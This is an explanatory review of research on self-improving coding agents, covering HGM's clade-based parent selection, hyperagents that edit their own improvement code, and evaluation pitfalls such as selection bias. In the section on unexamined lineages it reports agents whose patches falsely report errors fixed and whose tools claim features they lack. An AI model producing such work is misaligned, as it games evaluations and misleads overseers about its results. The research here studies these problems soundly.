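In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues judge each variant by its clade, which is the variant together with all its descendants. They take the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley.

Their Huxley–Gödel Machine (HGM) starts from almost the same agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), and its agents also rewrite their own code. The difference is in how the search spends its budget. Ideally, it would choose parents by their clade metaproductivity:

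$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a)=E\left[\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)}U(a')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current tree of agents, $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, $C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in that final tree, and $U$ is an agent's true success rate. $\pi$ is the search procedure, which appears because the result depends on how the search continues. The clade metaproductivity of $a$ is the expected success rate of the best agent in its clade at the end of the search.

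Nobody can measure this value while the search is still running, so HGM estimates it from the tests it has already paid for. It adds up all the tasks that agents in the clade have solved, $n_s^C$, and all those they have failed, $n_f^C$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{n_s^C}{n_s^C+n_f^C}$$

The definition is based on the best agent in the clade, but the estimate averages test results across the whole clade. Suppose a clade has one agent that solves 60% of tasks and three that solve 20%. With equal numbers of tests, the estimate is 30%. HGM reduces this gap by testing promising agents more often. If the strong agent gets 50 tests and the others get 10 each, the estimate rises to 45%.

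### Thompson sampling

A clade's success rate doesn't show how many tasks it is based on. A clade that has solved 1 of 2 tasks and a clade that has solved 30 of 60 both have a rate of 50%, but the first could easily turn out to be much better or worse than that.

Statisticians often describe this problem with a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Always playing the machine with the best record risks missing a better one, while trying every machine equally often wastes money on bad ones. Thompson sampling is one solution. For each machine, the gambler works out how plausible each possible payout rate is, given the results so far, and draws one rate at random, with more plausible rates more likely to be drawn. The gambler then plays the machine with the highest draw and updates its record.

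When each result is either a success or a failure, the plausibilities follow a Beta distribution. If all rates are equally plausible at the start, the distribution after $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+n_s,\,1+n_f)$. Its mean is $(1+n_s)/(2+n_s+n_f)$, and it gets narrower as results accumulate. After one success and one failure, about 22% of draws are above 70%. After 30 successes and 30 failures, fewer than 0.1% are. Options with few tests therefore get a high draw now and then and can be chosen for more tests, while options with a long record of failure almost never get one.

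To pick a parent, HGM makes one draw for each agent from

$$\theta_a\sim\mathrm{Beta}\left(\tau(1+n_s^C),\ \tau(1+n_f^C)\right)$$

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it is 1 at the start, 2 at the halfway point and 10 when a tenth is left. A larger $\tau$ leaves the mean unchanged but narrows the distribution, so the search explores at first and later concentrates on the clades with the best records.

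### Making a child or testing more

In the DGM, every new agent goes straight into testing. Wang and colleagues object that an agent keeps using up tests even after failing nine tasks in a row, while an older and more promising agent gets none. HGM treats creating a child and running a test as separate actions, and each test covers only one agent on one task.

After $N$ tests, the search makes a new child if $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents in the tree. Otherwise it tests an existing agent, chosen by Thompson sampling on each agent's own results. After 800 tests, this rule gives a tree of about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each. At 60 tests per agent, the same budget would cover only 13 agents.

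At the end, HGM compares agents at a low percentile of the distribution of each agent's possible success rates and returns the one with the highest value. The agent's true success rate is very probably above this value. Choosing by observed success rate could instead return an agent that had attempted only two tasks and solved both.

When tests are spread this thinly, different agents attempt different tasks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, point out that an agent can look good just because it got easy ones. Running many tests in parallel makes this worse, since easy tasks usually finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents solve their first ten tasks, after which their scores fell quickly. They report that the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but most agents never get that many.

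### An example with two variants

Suppose variant A has solved 10 of 20 tasks and variant B has solved 8. Each has two working children. A's children each solved 5 of the 20 tasks, and B's children each solved 9. A's clade (A and its children) has solved 20 of 60 tasks, and B's has solved 26 of 60. In a real search the children could also become parents, but the table covers only the choice between A and B.

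| Rule | Chance of picking A | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest scorer | 100% | 0% |
| DGM (own score and number of children) | 65% | 35% |
| HGM, start of the search | 13% | 87% |
| HGM, a quarter of the budget left | 1% | 99% |

The DGM favours A because both variants have the same number of children and A has the higher score. HGM draws from $\mathrm{Beta}(21,41)$ for A and $\mathrm{Beta}(27,35)$ for B, and the draw for B is usually higher. A gap as large as the one between the two pairs of children would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence for B is not overwhelming. HGM still becomes almost certain to choose B late in the search, because $\tau$ narrows the distributions without any new tests.

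### The link to the Gödel Machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true clade metaproductivity could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel Machine. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Only the agent chosen at the end counts, and there are no rewards along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
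- The machine knows the utility function, so it doesn't need to spend anything on tests.
- Proofs cost nothing, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known budget.

Under these assumptions, the Gödel Machine only has to decide whether to keep the current agent or switch to its newest child. It can't go back to an agent it has abandoned, so every agent it can still reach from a given choice belongs to that choice's clade. The clade metaproductivity therefore equals the expected final score for that choice, and the machine should choose the option with the higher value.

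The proof is short because the true value of clade metaproductivity already includes the hard part, how the rest of the search will turn out. HGM has only an estimate of that value, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the estimate. HGM also has to spend compute on noisy tests and can return to any agent in its tree. The theorem is a reason to estimate clade metaproductivity, but experiments have to show whether the estimate is any good.

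### How well each rule predicts

Wang and colleagues tested the estimate on finished search trees. For each agent, they took the highest score among its descendants and checked how closely each system's selection criterion tracked it. The criterion was the agent's own score for the DGM and for SICA, an earlier self-improving agent that always modifies its best version so far. For HGM, they left the agent's own tests and the branch with the best descendant out of the estimate, which would otherwise have been computed partly from the result it was meant to predict.

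The table shows the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The weighted versions give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

| Benchmark and weighting | SICA's criterion | DGM's criterion | HGM's clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
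| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score predicts the success of its descendants only moderately. The clade estimate does better in every row, though its advantage is small on SWE-bench without weighting. The correlations seem to come from a separate search tree for each system, which would mean the criteria were predicting different outcomes. The clade estimates also use all the results available at the end of the run, many of which did not exist when the search chose parents.

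Even if the clade estimate predicts better, some agents may not be better than others at improving themselves. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analyses the original DGM runs on SWE-bench, where children scored an average of 1.1 points more than their parents, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. It then simulates the search using the DGM's selection rules and edits that are as likely to hurt as to help. The best simulated agent had a median score of 51%, compared with 50% for the best real agent. Random changes plus selection can therefore produce a lineage that seems to be good at improving itself.

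The clade estimate could still be useful in that case. A child inherits most of its parent's code, so testing the child also indirectly tests the parent, and pooling their results gives a less noisy measure of the code they share. The correlations can't distinguish this effect from a real difference in the ability to self-modify. One way to tell them apart would be to retest parents until their own scores are precise, then check whether the clade estimate still improves predictions.

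### Scores, computing time and human-built agents

In the comparison with the DGM and SICA, each system could run up to 800 single-task tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5-mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen model wrote the modifications and a small one solved the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
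| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved 34 of 60 tasks on SWE-bench, and the DGM solved 32. On Polyglot, HGM appears to have solved 18 tasks and the DGM 16, since the reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 59. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues report only one result per system.

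The saving in computing time is much larger. HGM needed less than half the DGM's CPU-hours on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot. Much of the saving probably comes from its parallel design, which lets a free processor start a new test or modification without waiting for another agent's evaluation to finish. All the systems had the same number of tests, so the saving is weak evidence that HGM picked better parents.

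A longer run of 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, at the time the best result on the leaderboard for an agent using GPT-5-mini. For this run, Wang and colleagues removed the file-editing tool from the starting agent, leaving only the shell, and raised the time limit from one hour to five. The earlier starting agent had solved 40% of its 60 tasks, so these two manual changes may have helped as much as the search did, although the test sets differ.

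They then compared the resulting agent with SWE-agent, a leading human-built scaffold, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. With GPT-5-mini, HGM's agent solved 83 of the 207 tasks that were not also in SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-agent solved 82. With GPT-5, HGM's agent solved 171 of all 300 tasks, one more than SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the best checked entry on the leaderboard. Wang and colleagues call this human-level design, and the results can fairly be called a tie with the best public scaffold of October 2025. This is a stronger result than the DGM's tie with OpenHands, because HGM began this run with a much better agent.

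### Discounting distant descendants

HGM counts a test of a distant descendant as much as a test of the agent itself. Lai, Lai and Liu (2026), in *Beyond the Node*, argue that this misplaces credit, because a descendant may have little in common with its ancestor after many rounds of edits. Their system, Clade-AHD, searches for algorithms rather than agents, such as heuristics for finding the shortest route through a set of cities, but it also has to choose which earlier version to build on.

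Clade-AHD multiplies the weight of a descendant's result by 0.8 for each generation, so a child's result counts 0.8 and a grandchild's 0.64. It also permanently freezes a clade that has had enough tests if its average score is below a tenth of the best score so far. This threshold removes only hopeless branches, but when Lai and colleagues raised it to three tenths, the search began to lose promising ones.

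In ablations averaged over three runs, removing the discount made results 5.0% worse on routes through 50 cities, and removing freezing made them 7.8% worse. On a packing problem, removing either changed the results by less than 0.2%. The printed pseudocode leaves the discount's effect unclear, because it first adds each result to every ancestor at full weight and then sums over the descendants again. Taken literally, this would give distant descendants more weight, although the published code may work differently.

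*RSI-Opt* (2026), which evolves agents that design optimisers for training models, still picks each parent by its own score and number of children rather than by its clade.

### Comparing variants before changing them

The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026, takes over HGM's rules for choosing between tests and modifications and for picking a variant. It changes what the model reads before it writes a modification. When all three options are available, it chooses among them with fixed odds:

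- **Clonal mutation (10%):** The model reads the log of one failed task, as in HGM.
- **Reaction-norm mutation (45%):** It reads the same agent's logs from two tasks, at least one of them a failure, and looks for a weakness that recurs.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization (45%):** It compares the logs of two agents from different lineages on the same task.

When a hybridization pairs an agent that solved the task with one that failed, the failing agent has to work out what the successful one did differently and adapt that behaviour to its own code. The system doesn't copy code between agents. If the selection rule picked the successful agent, that agent serves only as the example, and the new child belongs to the other agent's lineage.

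Liu and colleagues describe a case from a Polyglot task about chess queens. Agents in one lineage had learned to treat tests as strict contracts, matching the exact function names, expected values and error messages before writing any code. An agent from another lineage had failed the task, but after it was shown a successful log from the first lineage, its child solved it. HGM cannot pass an idea like this between branches.

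With Qwen3.6-35B and a budget of 200 tests, the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and HGM scored 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was larger on the small Polyglot set, where they scored 93.2% and 77.9%. Removing reaction-norm mutation lowered the Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot score to 79.7%, and removing hybridization lowered it to 74.6%.

The version without hybridization did slightly worse than HGM, even though it had an extra kind of evidence. This suggests that scores vary considerably from run to run, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only a few repeats. The method also depends on how well the model interprets the comparisons. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised in coding but weaker at general reasoning, the lead over HGM on SWE-bench shrank to one task. The system can also give extra weight to tasks that other agents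 have failed, to create more opportunities for comparison, but this feature had no effect in the experiments because the published setting gives those tasks the same weight as any other.

### Scoring edits before running them

HGM can't distinguish between two untested children, because both have the same flat distribution whatever their code contains. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) tries to solve this by predicting how good an edit is before running it.

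The method starts with 96 trial edits, each tested four times on 16 tasks. A separate model converts the text of each edit into 1,536 numbers, and a random projection reduces these to eight. A linear formula fitted to the trial results predicts an edited agent's success rate from the eight numbers and its parent's success rate. The search then runs for 24 steps, drawing parents from the four best agents so far. At each step, the model that writes the edits proposes eight, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted success rate.

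Darzi and colleagues found that the predictions were only weakly correlated with the measured results on held-out trial edits, with a rank correlation between 0.18 and 0.34. The table shows success rates on separate test tasks, averaged over twelve runs. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

| Method | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
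|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 82.3 | 81.2 | 57.4 | 22.0 |
| Parent's score only | 85.3 | 84.2 | 60.4 | 23.0 |
| HGM's parent choice | 86.5 | 85.1 | 64.0 | 25.7 |
| Scoring the edit | 86.6 | 87.0 | 65.2 | 28.4 |

Scoring the edit had the highest average in every column. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, it beat the version that used only the parent's score by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0). It beat HGM's rule by 1.9 points (interval −0.9 to 4.7), so the two may be equally good. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they differed by 0.1 points.

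All the methods used the same number of tests, but the trial edits took up about two thirds of the budget or more, leaving enough for only 24 further agents, while HGM's rule could test 144 or 176. The comparison covers only HGM's choice of parent, since every new agent immediately ran on all the search tasks. The scaffolds were also very simple, with a prompt and a loop that retries once. It is unclear whether eight numbers could capture what matters in a change to a larger codebase.

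Fu and colleagues use a language model as the judge instead. Their system, SIFT, compares a new agent with up to ten existing ones, each time showing the judge both agents' complete code and asking which is better. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, giving each agent a strength $\theta_i$ such that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability $\theta_i/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$. An agent with strength 3 should therefore win three out of four comparisons with an agent of strength 1. The search favours parents that rank high in both strength and test score and that it has not used often.

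Ten comparisons by the judge cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. On the full Polyglot benchmark with o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1%, and three repeats gave between 32.0% and 35.6%. The DGM had reached 30.7%, but with an older model writing the modifications. SIFT scored 29.8% without the judge and 31.6% with a weaker one. This suggests that a strong judge helps, although these are single runs. In a separate check, a Qwen judge's ranking matched the test scores better when it read the full program files (correlation 0.68) than when it read only the chain of edits (0.40).

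### Lineages that nobody has examined

These rules determine which code the search copies into future agents, most of them without any explanation of why that code works. In the example with A and B, the calculation uses only the counts of solved and failed tasks. B's children may do better because B has a safer editing tool, or because its prompt happens to suit the format the tests expect. If a change raises scores for a bad reason, every descendant that inherits it adds more successes to the clade, and HGM becomes more likely to build on that lineage. The formula of Darzi and colleagues is even harder to interpret, because its eight numbers are random mixtures with no meaning of their own.

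Wang and colleagues read some of the patches by hand. They print one as an example of an agent making several improvements in a single step. The patch adds a function that is supposed to fix errors automatically, but when a module is missing, for example, the function only notes that it "would attempt to install" it. It then returns the value that, according to its description, means the errors were fixed. Other agents saved records of their edits as files in their own codebase, so later records contained earlier ones, nested several layers deep. Wang and colleagues suggest that such records might help an agent plan ahead, but found them "mind-bending" to read.

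SIFT's judge reads the code, and in one search this changed the choice of agent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent with the highest search score had a new feature for checking its work that was switched off by default. Its rewritten shell tool was also described as remembering earlier commands but did not. The judge detected both problems and favoured another agent, which solved 36.7% of the full benchmark over three runs, compared with 28.1% for the top scorer and 29.2% for the starting agent. But the judge's task is to predict performance, which doesn't require marking down an unwanted behaviour that raises the score.

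## Letting the system edit its own improvement procedure

People wrote all of these selection rules, as well as the instructions a search follows to improve an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), for instance, uses a fixed diagnosis prompt to find ways to improve "coding ability" from a GitHub issue, a patch and test results. A task such as reviewing research papers doesn't provide these inputs.

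Scores are also a worse measure of a system's ability to modify itself outside coding. Reviewing papers, for example, doesn't involve editing code, so the system needs one program to review and another to edit. The score then mainly reflects the quality of the reviewer, so selecting for high scores no longer reliably selects for good editing. Adding a third program to improve the editor would create the same problem for the third program, because somebody would have to write that one too.

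### Two agents in one editable program

In March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proposed a solution called a hyperagent, a single codebase with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent edits the codebase, including its own code. In the DGM, a parent $p$ produces a child $c$ by following an instruction from a fixed procedure, so $c = p.\mathrm{modify}(p, \mathrm{instruct}(p))$. In a hyperagent, the meta agent decides what to change and can consult the archive $A$, so $c = p.\mathrm{modify}(p, A)$. It can look up variants and results from every branch, which the DGM doesn't allow.

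The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent sends the input to a frozen model in one call and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a shell tool, an edit tool and a one-line prompt to modify any part of the codebase at a given location. The prompt doesn't mention a goal or earlier test results, although the program receives the location of those results and the number of iterations left. The edit tool is less basic because it already includes string replacement, which the DGM had to discover.

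The meta agent may change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and number of model calls in both parts. It can't change the frozen models, the tasks, the evaluation function, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. This rule is almost the same as the DGM's, but it compares each agent's score with the average of the current top three scores instead of with a fixed 50%.

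The fixed evaluation function replaces work that people once did by hand. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that edited and tested its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed useless rules.

### Coding, paper review and robot rewards

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians with 95% intervals. With five runs, each interval extends from the worst run to the best.

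On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents' median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, with the same models and number of iterations as the DGM. The DGM's score had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%, a similar gain. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the best of the five hyperagent runs reached 38%, while three DGM runs averaged 40.7%. The DGM's hand-written instructions may still add a few points in the domain they were written for.

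The other main experiment combined two tasks in each run of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, a short program that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to earn a high score. The robot had to walk forward at a set speed during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its torso as high as possible.

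The table gives the test scores, with the range of the five runs in brackets. The human-made baselines are the reviewer from an automated research system called AI-Scientist-v2 and a reward function that rewards height.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% (59–75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0% (0–13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
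| No archive | 0% (0–56) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0% (0–51) | 0.000 (0–0.090) |
| DGM with instructions rewritten for these tasks | 59% (57–65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Human-made baseline | 63% | 0.348 |

In both domains, the worst run of the full system beat the best run of either ablation. If two versions were equally good, all five runs of one would beat all five runs of the other less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

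The rise from 0% to 71% overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because its replies weren't in the required format. About half the papers had apparently been accepted, since a reviewer that accepted 99% of them was right 49% of the time. Guessing in the right format would therefore score about 50%, so the agents gained about 20 points over guessing. The 8-point lead over the human-made reviewer was measured on 100 test papers and could be due to chance.

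The format problem also affects the ablations. Their median score of 0% is far below what guessing would score, so at least three of the five runs in each never solved the format problem. The version with a fixed meta agent is meant to stand in for Meta Agent Search, but it is much weaker. Meta Agent Search gives its model a goal and every earlier design, while the fixed meta agent gets only a one-line request to modify the code. This ablation therefore shows that letting a system replace a nearly empty instruction helps a great deal, but not that a system can improve on a good one.

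The DGM with rewritten instructions is a fairer comparison, and the hyperagents' lead over it is not statistically significant in either domain. On this evidence, hyperagents do not need a person to adapt the instructions to each domain, but they may not produce better results than a DGM whose instructions a person has adapted.

The version without an archive has the same weakness as the DGM's, in that each child replaces its parent however badly it scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not test a version that always builds on the best hyperagent so far.

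The robot test is a small example of a deceptive problem. Directly rewarding height produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping takes the torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which briefly lowers its reward. The full system's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the DGM with rewritten instructions often got stuck at standing. The best runs of both ablations also scored 0.348. Much of the early progress came from more mundane changes. In one run, the task agent received a list of the simulator's variables in generation 8, so it stopped using invented ones in its code.

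A run of 100 iterations used about 84 million tokens, 33 million of them for editing.

### Using the learned procedure in a new domain

If the meta agent has really become better at improving agents, it should also help with a task it has never worked on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, where the agent must choose the same grade, out of four, as a human expert.

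They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing it by the success of its descendants. For agent $i$ with score $\alpha_i$ and descendants $D(i)$, they computed

$$G(i)=\frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)}(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. A child's gain counts 0.6 and a grandchild's 0.36, because later gains owe less to the original agent. They then froze the meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents for grading, and measured how far the best one improved on the starting point.

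They also separated the two halves of the program by undoing the edits to one half and keeping the edits to the other.

| What came from the earlier run | Median gain in grading accuracy | Range of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0–13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0–56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 points | 55–66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54–63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the edited meta agent, which worked in all five runs. This is the best evidence that a search can improve its own improvement procedure. Agents from the DGM with rewritten instructions gained nothing when moved in the same way.

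The size of the gain again depends on the starting agent, which scores zero because it fails on format. Guessing among four grades should get about a quarter right. The improvement that carried over may be little more than the practice of reading the test results before editing. A person could have added that instruction to the first prompt in one sentence, and the experiment doesn't seem to include a version with it.

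A longer experiment tested whether such improvements build on one another. The meta agent could now keep editing itself, and the search ran for 200 iterations. It reached 64% when it started from the transferred hyperagents and 61% when it started from scratch, a difference that isn't significant. The transferred procedure therefore mostly provided a head start, which a new system had time to make up. The 64% is also barely above the 63% that the frozen meta agent had reached after 50 iterations. If better editing led to still better editing, the longer run should have ended clearly higher, unless the task left little room for improvement. There was at least some room, since a human-designed grader called ProofAutoGrader scored 67% on the same test.

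A hyperagent search starting from ProofAutoGrader raised the grader's accuracy from 67% to 70% on the test tasks and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the whole benchmark, which includes the tasks used during the search. Unlike the DGM experiments, this search started from a good human design, and it still improved it. The new grader correctly identifies more partly correct solutions. One edit also gave it the rough share of solutions that should get each grade, which may help on this benchmark without making it better at judging proofs.

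### Habits that nobody asked for

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues read through the code changes and the files that the agents had left behind. They found several ways of working that no prompt had requested:

- **Reading the results first:** One meta agent added a function that goes through recent test results, computes the success rate and puts it into the editing prompt.
- **Planning around the budget:** With more than five iterations left, the prompt suggests fundamental changes. With two or fewer, it asks for cautious fixes.
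- **Checking for one-sided answers:** A new check noticed that the reviewer accepted 99% of papers. After a correction, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.
- **Records of past scores:** A tracker stores each generation's score and compares the average of the last five entries with the five before.
- **Written memory:** A file with dated notes records which generations did best, why a change may have failed and what to try next.
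- **Reusable prompts:** The agents turned common instructions into templates.

The memory file shows how the notes influenced later edits. Generation 55 had been right on 63% of papers but rejected too many. Generation 66 accepted 94% and was right on only 52%. The next entry lists an earlier over-correction as the cause, and 62–64% accuracy with 55–65% rejections as the new target. Another lesson, from generation 54, was that a fixed procedure with a checklist works better than telling the model to be "rigorous and critical".

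These are examples from a reading of the code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't report how many runs developed each habit, and they didn't remove the habits one at a time to see which mattered. The habits are also less surprising than the paper's word "emergent" might suggest. The meta agent's code already received the location of the results and the number of remaining iterations, and the training data of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which wrote the edits, must have included many loggers and templates.

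A side experiment also let the newest agent rewrite the rule for picking parents, which began as random choice. In every run, the agents soon wrote a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each agent's score, $w\sqrt{\ln(N+1)/(n+1)}$, where $n$ is the agent's number of children, $N$ is the total number of children and $w$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus gives agents with few children more chances to be picked. The average score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written one. None of these differences is significant, and there is no sign that the agents found a better rule than the hand-written one.

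### Self-editing without a population

Before hyperagents, *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a single language-model agent that could edit its own improvement procedure. It rewrites its own code in memory while it runs. An ordinary search uses a fixed procedure $I$ to update the policy $\pi$, the part that solves tasks. Gödel Agent updates both: $\pi_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$, where $r_t$ is the latest score and $g$ is the goal. The model can inspect the agent's code, test it, change it or start another round. The algorithm keeps no archive, so the agent can't return to an earlier version unless it has saved one itself.

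With GPT-3.5 answering the questions, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% in mathematics and Meta Agent Search scored 53.4%. Gödel Agent also led by 1.5 points in reading, and its leads on multi-task and science questions were smaller than the noise. The mathematics result is weak evidence for self-editing, because Meta Agent Search had reached 67.5% on the same benchmark when it started from an empty archive.

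### What self-editing can add when the model is frozen

Lu (2026), in *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, asks what self-editing could achieve in principle if the resources behind it never change. The current version of the paper is called *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. Lu represents everything the system can consult, such as a frozen model or a fixed set of test results, as a resource $A$ that answers questions. The class

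$$\mathcal{C}(A)=\{D : D\le_T A\}$$

contains every yes-or-no problem $D$ that some program with access to $A$ can answer correctly for all inputs. The program may take as much time and memory as it needs, provided that it eventually stops.

The argument has three steps:

1. At any moment, the whole system, including its meta agent and archive, is a finite amount of data. Each edit is a computation that may consult $A$.
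2. One ordinary program can therefore simulate the system's entire history. It starts with the first version, applies every edit and stores the archive. The meta agent is part of the data it simulates, so it makes no difference if the system rewrites that too.
3. If the self-editing system always ends with the right answer to $D$, so does the simulator. $D$ was therefore in $\mathcal{C}(A)$ from the start.

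Therefore, no number of edits or stored variants can take the system outside this class. For example, the system can't decide, for every program with access to $A$, whether that program will ever stop. The frozen model doesn't enlarge the class either, because with fixed weights, no randomness and a time limit, its replies are the output of an ordinary program.

This limit is less restrictive for scaffold search than it sounds. Python can express any scaffold, so the search space contained every possible design before the first edit. Rewriting the editor can't add designs to that space, but it can change which ones the search finds and how soon. Lu stresses that the theorem doesn't limit speed, accuracy or usefulness. For example, an agent could keep getting faster indefinitely by storing the answers to more and more questions, without leaving $\mathcal{C}(A)$. The gains of the DGM and of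 hyperagents are all compatible with the theorem, and much larger gains would be too.

Lu's more practical point concerns information. A system can't tell apart two situations that look identical to it, however much internal processing it does, even if they require different answers. An agent can't work out from its own code which papers a conference prefers, but it can learn something about those preferences from past decisions. Feedback can therefore provide information that self-editing can't. Lu notes that freezing the DGM's model doesn't by itself fix the system's resources, because the environment may supply new information. In the hyperagent experiments, the tasks stayed the same throughout, and progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think the fixed tasks and feedback may be the reason.

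Self-editing can also take much longer than a simpler method. In a small experiment, Lu had a learner identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions, and let it revise the order of its questions. The learner adapted after the mix of inputs changed, but a simple fixed method, which picked each question from the current sample, did better. On average, the fixed method could deduce the answers for 53% of inputs, compared with 50% for the self-revising learner, and took about a ninth of the time.

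*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives a related limit for the test suites and automated reviewers that judge new versions. The limit still applies when search replaces proof, as in the DGM, if whatever proposes the changes can adapt to the evaluator. A hyperagent's meta agent can adapt in this way because it has access to the test results and can rewrite how it responds to them.

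## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and stronger models

A search that can adapt to its tests may produce a scaffold that does well only on those tests. Most users want the scaffold to solve unseen tasks of the same kind, and perhaps to handle other kinds of task or work with a newer model. Each of these abilities needs separate evidence, because a scaffold can have one without the others.

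### Why the winning score is too high

Even a search that improves nothing will produce a variant with a good score. Suppose it writes 40 variants that all have a true success rate of 40%, and tests each one on 60 tasks. On average a variant solves 24 tasks, but the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60\times0.4\times0.6}\approx3.8$. The highest of 40 independent results is typically about 2.16 standard deviations above the average, so the top variant solves about 32 tasks, or 54%, even though its true success rate is 40%.

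More generally, if $N$ variants have the same true rate $p$ and each attempts $m$ tasks, the expected score of the best one is roughly

$$p+c_N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

where $c_N$ is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.16 for 40 and 2.51 for 100. In this example, the winner's score exceeds its true rate by about 10 points with 10 variants, 14 with 40 and 16 with 100. Using 200 tasks instead of 60 would reduce the 14 points to between 7 and 8. Statisticians call this error selection bias. A test on fresh tasks removes it, because the winner is unlikely to be as lucky twice.

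Real searches are usually less misleading than this. Their variants differ in quality, so the top scorer tends to be good as well as lucky. All variants also attempt the same tasks, and if some tasks are easy or impossible for every variant, the scores vary less than independent draws would.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's (DGM's) best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, which includes those 50. If its 19 successes during the search count towards its total of 69, it solved 50 of the other 175 tasks, or 29%. The starting agent had solved about 14% of both the search tasks and the full benchmark, so roughly 14 points of the 24-point gain carried over to new tasks.

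Darzi and colleagues kept their final test tasks out of the search. From each run, they took the trial edit with the highest score on 16 tasks and tested it on 100 or 145 new ones. On average, it beat the starting scaffold by only 1.6 to 3.2 points. Their full search, which used 48 or 64 further tasks to choose a winner, produced agents that gained 4 to 8 points. These gains are modest, but they are averages over twelve runs and contain no selection bias.

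### New tasks from the same benchmark

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a search that raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 without changing the model, and reports strong transfer to other tasks and models. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues reran this method on the corrected version of the benchmark. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose the final scaffold and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the final scaffold solved 63.2% of the test tasks, the same as the starting scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

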